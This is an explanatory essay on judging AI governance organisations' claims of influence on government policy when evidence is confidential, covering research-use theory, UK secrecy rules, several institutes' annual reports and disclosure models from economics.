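# Assessing the real influence of AI safety policy research when evidence is private

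## What influence on government means and why its evidence is often private

AI governance research is meant to inform how governments and companies manage advanced AI, including its safety risks. Think tanks, universities, charities and AI companies produce it. Typical questions are which AI systems a government should test before release and what their developers should have to report. Organisations in the field often tell funders that their work has changed what governments do. Some of these claims rest on public documents, while others rest on private evidence, meaning evidence of influence that outsiders cannot see because of classification, official confidentiality or discretion.

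### Who does the research and how it reaches officials

People in the field often hold several posts at once. The paper *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) has contributors from specialist institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and from the AI company Google DeepMind. One of them, Claire Dennis, has a background in diplomacy and is a research scholar at GovAI, an affiliate of an Oxford University initiative and a senior AI adviser to the UN Center for Policy Research. Careers in government are common too. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that it is "far from inevitable" that evidence will inform policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote that paper with nineteen others, has served three US presidential administrations.

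The dataset behind *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 45 organisations that work on AI safety outside technical research, in policy, governance and advocacy. They vary a good deal in form. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, one person's notes from trying to map the field in 2026, a former member of Congress founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group with 34 employees. The notes also describe CnAISDA, a Chinese network that advises the government in Beijing with no staff and almost no budget.

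Philanthropists pay for much of this work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder, and its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and its expected giving in 2026 at $1 billion. Those figures cover technical research as well as policy. Many of the digest's numbers are best guesses, and its compiler did not know how much Coefficient Giving had spent on non-public grants.

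AI companies are becoming a source of the money. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025, but the digest forecasts $250 million from it in 2026. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has forecast that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since listed its shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some established funders also have much of their wealth tied to AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* presents philanthropy as a way for organisations to do policy work independently of corporate interests, but that independence is less certain when a donor's wealth depends on the value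 of AI companies.

Research reaches officials by several routes, and some leave far more evidence than others. Papers and responses to government consultations usually become public, so anyone can compare them with later policy. A briefing may leave only a calendar entry. When a researcher helps an official draft a rule, the final text can include the researcher's wording without crediting them. Some researchers sit on advisory committees. Others join a government office temporarily on loan from their employer, known as secondment, or leave research for a government job and take their ideas with them.

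Contacts also differ in depth. *Improving the Influence of Evidence* contrasts rare formal occasions, such as advisory committees, with "professional friendships", in which researchers and decision-makers trust each other over many years. The UK workshop that Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) describe in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* falls somewhere between the two. It brought together four practitioners from regulatory bodies, five senior university researchers and four people from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. Outsiders know about the workshop because its organisers wrote it up, which people rarely do for a phone call between friends.

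Talk matters most in legislatures. Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who spent decades studying how governments use research, told an MIT class that the US Congress has a face-to-face, oral culture with about ten minutes of reading a day, according to the class notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*. Research can therefore influence legislators by word of mouth without leaving a document for an evaluator to find.

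### Uptake, influence and results

Uptake is officials' use of research, whether or not it changes a decision. An official who reads a paper, cites it or copies a paragraph from it has taken it up. Influence is the difference research makes to what officials believe, write or decide. If a minister settles on a plan in March and finds a supportive paper in June, the paper has had uptake but no influence on the choice of plan. Research can also have influence without any visible change in policy, as when a briefing persuades a ministry to drop a bad idea before anyone outside has heard of it.

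Changing a policy is also different from improving the world. Weiss's example for the MIT class was DARE, a programme in which uniformed police officers visited American schools for an hour a week to teach children to refuse drugs. Between 60 and 80 per cent of school districts ran it, and Congress passed a resolution in its favour every year, so the people behind it could truthfully have claimed an enormous effect on policy. But randomised evaluations found that children who took it were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers.

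Weiss then interviewed decision-makers in sixteen districts across four states where such evaluations had taken place. Some districts kept DARE because pupils got to know a police officer as a person. Many others were cutting it back or ending it, eight years after the first evaluation results. By then teenage drug abuse no longer looked like the crisis of the early 1980s, so even in these districts it is hard to say how much the research contributed to the change.

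A new law can also change very little. Bellwether's *Systemic Impact* explains that in the US federal system, Congress sets broad goals and agencies then write the standards, procedures and enforcement mechanisms, and that competing interests can lobby again at that stage. A rule requiring AI developers to report large projects would have no practical effect if the reporting threshold were higher than any planned project, or if nobody read the reports.

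More influence is not always better, so proof that research had influence does not prove that it did good. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) includes Weiss's view that many of the social science ideas circulating among officials were "partial, oversimplified, inadequate, or wrong". She called the result "endarkenment". If a ministry adopts a mistaken memo word for word, the memo has had great influence and the public is worse off.

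### Deciding, reframing and justifying

In the 1960s the US government asked Weiss to evaluate part of its War on Poverty. *In Conversation* (Dale, 2003) recounts that she delivered three volumes and heard nothing back. That disappointment led her to study how officials use research. Her later work distinguished research that officials use to make a decision, research that changes how they see a problem, and research they use to justify what they have already decided.

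Most people imagine the first, or instrumental, use when they hear that research shaped a policy. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of Weiss's 1979 article, lists her conditions for it. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, reach those people while they are working on the question, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss considered it "wildly optimistic" to expect all this often, and thought that studies with a direct effect usually concerned narrow, low-level decisions.

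She considered conceptual use, which she called enlightenment, more common. Ideas from many studies gradually shape how officials define a problem and which options they consider. After years of papers, talks and conversations, an official might come to treat the computing power behind an AI system as a rough sign of its risk, but be unable to name the one that changed their mind. This may be the most important kind of influence research has, and it is the hardest to trace to any one institute.

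Research is also used for justification, which the National Research Council calls tactical use. Weiss told the MIT class that politicians most commonly use research to support a position they already hold. This can still be a form of influence. A study that arrives too late to affect a minister's choice of policy may still help the minister defend it against the finance ministry, so that the policy survives when it would otherwise have been dropped. A fair account would distinguish this influence on a policy's survival from influence on its origin.

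In practice, the kinds of use are hard to tell apart. The National Research Council points out that researchers have no access to officials' thinking, and that officials themselves probably cannot sharply distinguish the ways they use knowledge. Even a frank answer from the person who made the decision therefore does not establish how the research was used.

Attribution means assigning an outcome, or a measured share of it, to one cause. Contribution is the weaker claim that the research was one of several causes that together produced the outcome. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the research. If a ministry would have adopted the same rule on the same day anyway, a paper made no difference to the rule, however similar the two texts are. If the ministry would have adopted the rule a year later, the paper brought it forward by a year.

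Funders would like attribution because it would show what their money bought. According to a paper from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), they seldom get it because the policy process is complex and much policy research is too general to link to a particular decision. A claim of contribution is usually easier to defend, but it leaves open how to divide the credit.

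### Why the evidence is private

Classification is the most formal barrier. Britain has three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, according to the UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*. Most government information is OFFICIAL, meaning its exposure would do no more than moderate damage. Exposure of SECRET information could threaten life or seriously damage national security. Even people with a clearance may read a file only if they need the information for their work. The policy covers information the government receives as well as information it creates, and everyone who works with the government, including contractors, has a duty of confidentiality even when a document is unmarked. A researcher who helped draft a rule under those terms may be unable to prove it.

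Policy advice can stay private without being highly classified. Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to ask for official documents, but section 35 exempts information held by central government departments if it relates to making policy. *Section 35*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the Act, says the exemption is meant to give officials and outside experts a "safe space" to discuss options freely. A department must weigh the public interest in each case and release the information unless the case for withholding it is stronger. The exemption stops covering background statistics once the government has made its decision, and it never covers papers purely about carrying out a settled policy. However, the guidance explains that a department can sometimes decline even to confirm that it holds a document.

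In a 2017 tribunal case that the ICO cites, the Department for Work and Pensions did not want to reveal who had attended its Childcare Implementation Taskforce, partly because the presence of a particular expert could show which topics were under discussion. The tribunal agreed that people could infer the general topics, but it rejected the argument that one release would lead to routine releases and stressed that cases about other taskforces would depend on their own facts. Evaluators who ask for similar records therefore cannot know in advance which ones they will get. The exemption concerns a department's duty to disclose and does not itself stop an institute from publishing its own memo.

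Many meetings between researchers and officials take place under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. A research institute can therefore report that someone at a meeting approved of its proposal, but not that this person was the head of AI policy at the ministry concerned, which is the detail that would make the report convincing. Some meetings are "off the record", which is stricter.

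Organisations sometimes keep their influence private even when no rule requires it, because they want to keep an official's trust or let a minister take the credit. Officials may have political reasons for discretion too. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety funders, for promoting AI "doom". Officials who took advice from groups with such ties might understandably prefer not to disclose it, though this is an inference, not a documented case.

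It is also hard to tell whether a group is working discreetly or is inactive. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* cite one group's website, which has a statement of concern and contact details, as an example of a project that someone started and dropped. But the writer has also heard that the group may be doing some things quietly.

| Reason the evidence is private | Who can see it | What an outsider can see |
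|---|---|---|
| Classification | People with the right clearance who need it for their work | Usually only the policy that the government announces |
| Confidential policy advice | Ministers, officials and, for their own part in it, outside experts | Background statistics after the decision, and whatever the department releases |
| Chatham House Rule | Everyone at the meeting | What people said, without names or affiliations |
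| An organisation's discretion | The organisation and the officials it dealt with | Whatever the organisation chooses to show |

The last row is the only one where the party that claims influence also controls the evidence for it. Such an organisation could open its files to an evaluator at any time, so its silence is less excusable than that of a researcher bound by law.

### A hypothetical memo

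Suppose an institute privately sends a ministry an unpublished memo proposing a reporting threshold for large AI training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Developers would have to notify the government of any run that uses more computing power than the threshold. Eight months later the ministry adopts a reporting threshold, but officials will not say why.

The institute has a copy of the memo and a record of sending it, and the public can read the ministry's rule. Only people inside the ministry know what happened in the eight months between, and perhaps no one person there knows all of it.

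The institute would like to make an impact claim, which is a statement that specific research influenced a specific decision in a specific way. "Our memo led the ministry to act" is too vague because it doesn't specify how the memo affected the decision. The memo might have persuaded the ministry to have a threshold at all, brought forward a rule that was coming anyway, or supplied the number in that rule. Each version has a different counterfactual, and evidence for one may be useless for another. A civil servant might also have used the memo only to defend a choice that the minister had already made.

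There are also rival explanations for the decision. Ministry staff may have begun work on a threshold before the memo arrived, or borrowed the idea from another country. A second institute may have privately sent a similar memo and may now be making the same claim to its own funders. The public record could look the same even if nobody at the ministry had opened the first institute's memo.

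## What AI governance organisations report about their own influence

AI governance organisations make many of their impact claims in public annual reports. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group that spent $5.1 million, also published an *Annual Report 2025*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works mainly on US policy, published its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) as a short letter to supporters.

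ControlAI is closer to a campaign than a research institute. It aims to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the headline figures in its *2025 Impact report* concern lawmakers. Gradient Institute, which also published a *2025 Impact Report*, is an Australian research charity that advises companies and government departments.

The claims in these reports fall into five kinds: outputs, access, official positions, uptake and changed decisions. Outputs are things the organisation produced, such as papers or trained fellows. Access is contact with officials or lawmakers, and an official position is a formal role in a government process. A changed decision means that a government did something it would otherwise not have done, or did it at another time or in another form.

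| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | GovAI lists 28 publications | That the papers exist and who wrote them | Whether any official read them |
| Output | GovAI puts about 60% of its alumni in longer-term AI governance jobs after a year | Careers, from public profiles | How many would have had such jobs anyway |
| Access | ControlAI briefed over 200 parliamentarians | Only meetings that a participant discloses | What the parliamentarians did afterwards |
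| Official position | A GovAI director was a vice-chair for the EU Code of Practice | The appointment | Which passages the vice-chair changed |
| Uptake | IAPS research went into two bills in Congress | The bills, beside earlier IAPS papers | Whether the drafters had the idea from someone else |
| Changed decision | ControlAI "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords | That the debates took place and who asked for them | Whether they would have happened anyway |

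### Publications, people and meetings

Claims about outputs are the easiest to check. GovAI gives titles and authors for its 28 publications, reports and working papers, and for eight other pieces. A report by a single researcher and a paper with 44 authors count as one item each, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the work was GovAI's. Simple counts can also be uncertain. GovAI's director writes that 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025, but the figure in the chapter on training is 81. The two figures may be based on different definitions.

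The figure for alumni careers is harder to interpret. GovAI had 9,700 applications in 2024 for what must have been 36 places, since it describes the 81 fellows of 2025 as a 125 per cent increase. With about 270 applications for each place, the people selected were probably strong candidates who already wanted to work on AI governance, and they would often have found jobs in the field without a fellowship. A better test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 45 per cent of those applicants were working in AI governance a year later, the fellowship would have raised that share by about 15 percentage points, not 60, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike.

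Some claims of access are well documented. Speakers at a GovAI event in London in November 2025 included Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI and online safety, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, either of whom could confirm it. Two months earlier, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group held a closed roundtable with 10 to 15 experts on Britain's place in international AI policy, under the Chatham House Rule. GovAI gives the date, partner and topics but doesn't name the participants or claim that the discussion changed anyone's mind. The roundtable's stated purpose was to inform research, so GovAI may mainly have taken ideas from the guests.

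ControlAI reports 200 briefings and a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The coalition is easier to check, because lawmakers can be held to a statement they publicly support, while a private briefing may leave no trace. The two numbers cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because ControlAI also works with parliaments outside Britain. They also do not show how lawmakers will vote.

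### Bills, plans and debates

ControlAI writes that it "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords and that its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. These are claims to have changed decisions about what to discuss, not which policies to adopt. Parliamentary records can confirm that a debate took place and who opened it, but they seldom show why it was held. A peer who had worried about AI for years might have asked for the same debate without any briefing, or ControlAI might have supplied the idea, the evidence and much of the speech.

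IAPS says that America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, "reflected" its recommendations on research priorities and on location verification (checking where exported AI chips are). It also reports that two bills in Congress incorporated its research, with the Chip Security Act drawing on its location verification work and the Stop Stealing Our Chips bill on its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls.

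Saying that a recommendation was "reflected" in the plan means that the two are similar. An outsider can check this by comparing a dated IAPS recommendation with the plan, but to judge IAPS's influence they would also need to know what companies, officials and other think tanks had proposed by then. "Incorporated" is stronger because it implies that the bill's drafters used IAPS's work, which a sponsor's office could confirm or deny. IAPS calls the result "real legislative impact". A bill is good evidence that its drafters adopted an idea, but it changes the law only if Congress passes it.

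Some of LawAI's claims are easier for outsiders to check than others. It says it drafted model legislation and reviewed proposed policy for state and federal legislatures, but it does not identify the bills, perhaps because the legislators wanted discretion. It also reports playing a part in the fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws and in a Californian report on frontier AI. In July 2025 its director, Christoph Winter, spoke to a European Parliament committee in a session with a public recording. He recommended that the EU require AI systems to refuse illegal actions and that it strengthen the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Anyone can compare those recommendations with what the Parliament did next, though LawAI does not claim that the Parliament acted on either.

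### Gradient Institute's 80 per cent

Gradient Institute reports in its *2025 Impact Report* that it "shaped" 80 per cent of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. According to a footnote, this is the share of AI guidelines for industry from one department, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, that Gradient co-wrote or influenced from 2019 to 2025, although the figure appears under the heading "2025 by the numbers". The footnote links to the department's general publications page and gives neither a list of the guides nor a total. The text of the web version includes the 80 per cent figure without the footnote.

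"Influenced" could mean anything from drafting a chapter to sending in a comment. It is also unclear what counts as one guide, and three publications from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources show how much that matters. The National AI Centre, which is part of the department, published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) and *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), and the department itself published *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025). Suppose, for the arithmetic, that these were the only guides and that Gradient had no part in the one about AI-generated content.

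Gradient would then have shaped two guides out of three, or 67 per cent. The 2025 guidance consists of a basic version called Foundations, a longer one called Implementation practices, and three supporting tools and templates. If each of those counts separately, the share rises to six out of seven, or 86 per cent. If only the items that the government says Gradient developed count, it falls to four out of seven, or 57 per cent. Gradient could also have counted the 2024 standard and the 2025 guidance as one guide or two, since the National AI Centre describes the guidance as a development of the standard. Gradient's list may be longer than this one and its 80 per cent may be correct, but a reader cannot reproduce that figure.

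Government records support an important part of the claim, and they are far better evidence than an organisation's own word. Gradient reports that the National AI Centre engaged it in July 2025 to help develop practical guidance on using AI safely and responsibly. On the guidance's *Acknowledgements* page, the Centre confirms that it developed Foundations and the templates with Gradient. For Implementation practices, the Centre consulted more than 160 organisations and singles out three for their expertise: Gradient, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, and Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. It had named the same three as partners in creating the 2024 standard. Another footnote in Gradient's report divides the authorship in much the same way.

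Even so, acknowledgements are a rough guide to who did what. A later National AI Centre page, *Recognising our contributors*, credits Data61 and the Human Technology Institute for the implementation guidance, and Gradient only for Foundations and the templates. The Centre may have left Gradient out of the guidance credits just to avoid naming it twice.

CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)* contains a claim that is easier to test than Gradient's percentage because it identifies specific sections. A Data61 group writes that it led the development of the material on transparency and explainability in sections 4.2 and 4.4. A sceptic can read those sections and ask the Centre who drafted them.

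It is harder to say what would have happened without Gradient. The National AI Centre was already planning a second version of the standard at the start of 2025. Its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard V2 consultations expression of interest* invited people to online consultations in late January and early February, months before the July engagement, so some sort of update was likely anyway.

However, the Centre was then planning a fuller document that would keep to the standard's ten "guardrails", add practices for developers, and cover the labelling and watermarking of AI content. The guidance it released on 21 October instead had six practices, with a version for beginners and ready-made templates. If Gradient's engagement made a difference, it may well have been to that change of form, but there are other possible explanations. Lee Hickin, the Centre's executive director, mentions continuing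 work with industry when explaining the cut from ten to six, and the CSIRO group had been working on the update for about a year. The Centre's own staff could also have decided that the standard was too long.

The templates have a clearer history. Gradient had earlier written open-source governance templates for charities, with a grant from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, and had helped three charities try them out. It reports that these became the basis of some of the government's templates. Anyone could check this by comparing the two sets. If so, official advice to Australian businesses now includes work funded by an AI company's philanthropic arm. Google.org might call that a success, but people worried about corporate influence might disagree.

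Gradient's role also began well before the July engagement. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* reports that it contributed expertise to both documents. Its chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, belonged to the temporary expert group that the government consulted on the guardrails paper. Counting guides does not show whether an organisation gave this kind of advice or co-wrote the text.

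A contract could help establish what the Centre asked for in July. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources publishes details of contracts worth A$100,000 or more, though most contain confidentiality provisions. The terms would matter because a government that commissions a guide has usually already decided to have one, so the author would have influenced only the content, which the government would still have had to approve.

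### Three claims on the EU Code of Practice

GovAI, LawAI and Gradient say they played a part in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary guide to meeting the obligations that the EU AI Act places on companies developing general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its Safety and Security Chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm.

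Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting. LawAI describes Winter's role advising the European AI Office on the Safety and Security Chapter as a "unique legal advisory role". Gradient staff took part in the working groups on risk assessment and technical risk mitigation.

Vice-chairs shared responsibility for drafting the text, while ordinary participants mostly commented on it. The AI Office ran the process and appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups, who wrote successive drafts and revised them in response to comments from hundreds of participants from companies, universities and civil society. Winter advised the AI Office, but LawAI does not disclose what questions he answered or what he concluded. LawAI may not be free to share this, because legal advice to a public authority is often confidential.

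It is easy to confirm that someone was a vice-chair, and the role is good evidence that they had an opportunity to influence the Code, but it does not show which passages would be different without them. If a clause obliges developers to let outside experts test a model, the vice-chair might have proposed it, accepted it from a participant, weakened it after companies objected, or argued against it and lost. The published clause and the job title would be the same in every case. The AI Office released successive drafts, and comparing them can show roughly when a passage was added or removed, but not who was responsible.

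The Office would also have appointed somebody else if Anderljung had declined. With a replacement of similar views, the Code might have been much the same, even if Anderljung wrote a good deal of it. A vice-chair also contributes judgement, time and negotiating skill as well as research, so a large personal effect on the Code would not necessarily be an effect of GovAI's papers.

Two former LawAI research scholars started work at the AI Office in 2025, and LawAI expected two more scholars and a former summer fellow to follow in 2026. These alumni might carry LawAI's ideas into the Office. They also complicate any later evaluation, because an evaluator who asks the Office whether LawAI's advice was useful could be asking one of them.

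GovAI states only that Anderljung held the role. Gradient Institute writes that it helped shape the "technical standards, codes, and scientific assessments that will govern AI globally". LawAI's interim director of EU law, Emily Gillett, writes that the team has "contributed significantly" to putting EU AI regulation into practice. All three may have contributed, but a funder who supported all three and added up their successes would count the same Code three times.

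### Failures, rival explanations and the purpose of the reports

GovAI, LawAI, IAPS and Gradient report plenty of activity but hardly any setbacks. Gradient counts 12 advisory boards and working groups but does not indicate how often they took its advice. IAPS names two bills that used its research but does not mention any that left it out. In November 2025, LawAI published doubts about the legal basis of a leaked executive order against state AI laws. President Trump later signed an order. LawAI describes its commentary and its staff's press interviews but does not discuss whether the criticism affected the order.

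Organisations' accounts of their influence also omit rival explanations, even when they share the credit. The Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$30 million over four years. Gradient Institute had been arguing for one since July 2023, through four formal submissions, a paper with Good Ancestors Policy and a joint presentation to officials in Canberra. It reports that the new institute's scope is close to what it proposed, and acknowledges that many organisations contributed. It then concludes that it helped make the case "and the government acted", which suggests that the case prompted the decision.

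Another plausible reason is that Australia wanted an institute mainly to keep up with its partners. Britain announced its own around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and by 2025 Gradient was taking part in testing exercises with an international network of such bodies. Gradient was making the argument before Bletchley, which counts in its favour. But the government took more than two years to agree, and Gradient does not explain what changed in that time.

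It would be unfair to treat this as concealment. An annual report is meant to tell donors and partners what an organisation did, and they were not promised an evaluation. The web page for GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* accurately describes it as "useful information about our team, programs, and activities". GovAI does not claim in the report to have changed any particular government decision. Also, if an organisation named every official who had ignored its advice, fewer officials would soon be willing to meet with it.

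That defence is weaker for claims about effects. Gradient introduces its case studies as stories of "real-world impact", and IAPS follows its account of legislative impact by asking readers who have found its work valuable to donate. GovAI and LawAI also ask for donations in their reports. A donor may have little other evidence, and so may use an annual report as an evaluation even though the organisation never meant it to be one.

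## What can be inferred when evidence is withheld or selected

Annual reports leave out a good deal, sometimes because an organisation isn't free to publish it and sometimes because it would rather not. Readers can still learn something from these omissions, but how much depends on the reason for them.

### Missing traces

Suppose the institute in the earlier example claims that its memo supplied the design of the ministry's reporting threshold. If the claim is true, ministry staff probably wrote an options paper with a similar design before the minister decided. An evaluator looks for that paper and does not find it.

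Let s be the probability that the evaluator would find such a paper if the impact claim is true and the ministry publishes everything (the sensitivity). Let f be the probability of finding it if the claim is false (the Type I error rate). The likelihood ratio is s/f if the evaluator finds the paper and (1 − s)/(1 − f) if the evaluator finds nothing.

*Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) gives values for a similar case, in which one organisation's publication may have influenced another's strategy. If it did, there is a 0.95 chance that the publication broadly agrees with the document behind the strategy. If it did not, the chance is still 0.50, because institutions often share a position without having influenced each other. These values are judgements, not measured frequencies. They give a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.50, or 0.1, for finding no broad agreement. Someone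 who had thought the claim of influence as likely to be true as false would then give it odds of 1 to 10, a probability of 9 per cent.

Now suppose that the ministry keeps a share c of such papers secret. The chance of finding one falls to s(1 − c) if the claim is true and f(1 − c) if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of finding nothing becomes:

(1 − s(1 − c)) / (1 − f(1 − c))

If the ministry hides 80 per cent of its papers, the likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.90, or 0.9, so belief falls only from 50 to 47 per cent.

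| Share of papers kept secret | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Belief after finding nothing | Belief after finding the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 29% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 41% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% | 66% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | Cannot happen |

A paper that turns up is equally strong evidence at any level of secrecy, because 1 − c cancels out of the ratio. Secrecy only makes finding one less likely. If none turns up, even total secrecy just leaves the probability of influence where it started, so classification can explain a lack of evidence but is not evidence of influence.

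The formula assumes that the ministry hides papers at the same rate whether or not the claim is true. But a ministry embarrassed about borrowing from outsiders might hide 80 per cent of papers when a memo mattered and only 50 per cent when it did not. The ratio would then be 0.81/0.75, or 1.08, and finding nothing would slightly support the institute's claim. If the ministry liked to credit outside experts, finding nothing would count against the claim. An institute that argues from the ministry's embarrassment should have some evidence of it.

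Finding no traces is also weaker evidence against influence when a single decision could have hidden them all. Suppose the evaluator looks for ten unrelated traces, each with the values above, and finds none. If the ministry decides separately whether to release each one, the ratios multiply to 0.35 and belief drops from 50 to 26 per cent. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that a single confidentiality order covers all ten, finding nothing is about equally likely with or without influence, and belief stays at almost exactly 50 per cent. Befani likewise allows evaluators to multiply the values only for independent pieces of evidence.

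An evaluator could estimate c from the share of comparable papers the ministry has released on other decisions. The institute should not set the values itself. Befani warns that people who favour a claim tend to underestimate sensitivity, because a low value makes a missing trace less damaging. With no secrecy, lowering s from 0.95 to 0.60 would raise the ratio from 0.1 to 0.8. Overestimating secrecy has a similar effect.

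Process tracing tests an explanation against the traces that each step should have left. *Process tracing and the problem of missing data* (Gonzalez Ocantos and Laporte, 2019) points out that a causal account is difficult to validate when key steps lack documentation.

### Silence as bad news

An institute also chooses what to show from its own files. Economists have studied this kind of choice mainly in sellers who know more about a product than buyers do.

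In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller can't gain from vagueness and so discloses the true number.

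Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

The same argument applies to influence. Suppose the strength of an institute's evidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a funder values each institute at the strength it expects. If every institute stays silent, the funder values each at 0.5, so those with stronger evidence gain by showing it. Once they do, the funder infers that the silent institutes lie between 0 and 0.5 and values each at the average, 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only an institute with no evidence has nothing to gain from disclosing.

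Milgrom acknowledges that in his model the buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A funder cannot verify that statement about an AI governance institute's files, so the model does not justify treating every missing document as damning.

### Hiding behind real confidentiality

Unravelling also fails when some organisations cannot disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information to release. According to Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, the same model can describe people who have information but cannot credibly convey it.

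Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat Dye's model as a case in which disclosure randomly costs either nothing or an infinite amount. Binding confidentiality looks much like this, because it prevents some researchers from publishing a memo but not others, and an outsider may not know which researchers it binds.

Let q be the probability that an institute is able to disclose, and assume that this has nothing to do with how strong its evidence is. Institutes that are able to disclose do so if their evidence is at least as strong as some threshold t. The silent group then has two parts. A share 1 − q of all institutes cannot speak, and their evidence has an average strength of 1/2. A further share qt could speak but have evidence below the threshold, with an average of t/2. The funder cannot tell them apart and values every silent institute at the average for the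 whole group:

((1 − q)/2 + qt²/2) / (1 − q + qt)

An institute exactly at the threshold does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives:

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

With r = √(1 − q), the positive solution is t = r/(1 + r).

If three quarters of institutes are able to disclose, r is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3. Out of 100 institutes, 50 disclose, 25 cannot, and 25 could but choose not to because their evidence is weak. Half of the silent institutes are therefore silent by choice. The funder values the evidence of every silent institute at 1/3, but the average is 1/6 for those that chose silence and 1/2 for those that cannot disclose. Institutes with weak evidence therefore gain at the expense of those bound by confidentiality, including any with excellent evidence they cannot share.

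If only 19 per cent of institutes are able to disclose, r is 0.9 and the threshold rises to about 0.47. Out of 100 institutes, 81 cannot disclose, about 9 could but choose not to, and about 10 disclose. A silent institute is now probably unable to disclose. But nearly half of those that could disclose also stay silent, because real confidentiality is so common that their silence raises little suspicion.

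Proof of the restriction would remove much of that cover. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces the failure of unravelling in several models to uncertainty about how much evidence the sender has and the sender's inability to prove a lack of it. An institute that can show a funder its confidentiality agreement has proved something similar, that it lacks permission to disclose. The funder can then value it at 1/2 instead of 1/3, and silence from institutes without such an agreement looks worse. This doesn't always work, since the agreement may itself be secret, or the institute may have asked for it. Some institutes also don't know whether a ministry used their memo, and that ignorance is even harder to prove.

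Many institutes are free to disclose their evidence but would lose something by doing so, such as an official's trust. Smith's slides include a model with a fixed penalty for disclosure. On the scale used here, a penalty of 0.1 would keep every institute with evidence weaker than 0.2 silent. Bertomeu and colleagues let the penalty vary and assume that only the sender knows how large it is. An institute with strong evidence might then publish nothing for fear of losing an official's trust, while another with weaker evidence and no such risk publishes everything. A funder who ranked the two by what they disclosed would rank the institute with weaker evidence higher.

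### Claims nobody can check and audiences that trust too much

These models assume that anyone can verify evidence once they see it. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world". An institute's evidence includes both kinds. Anyone can compare a dated memo with a rule, but praise from an unnamed official is much harder to check, and "shaped government policy" is close to the doctor's boast. When no one can check a claim, an institute with weak evidence can make the same claim as one with strong evidence instead of staying silent.

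When a quality is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against some visible event, such as a car breaking down. Research institutes have no obvious equivalent. They could hardly guarantee that a bill will pass, because that depends on much besides research.

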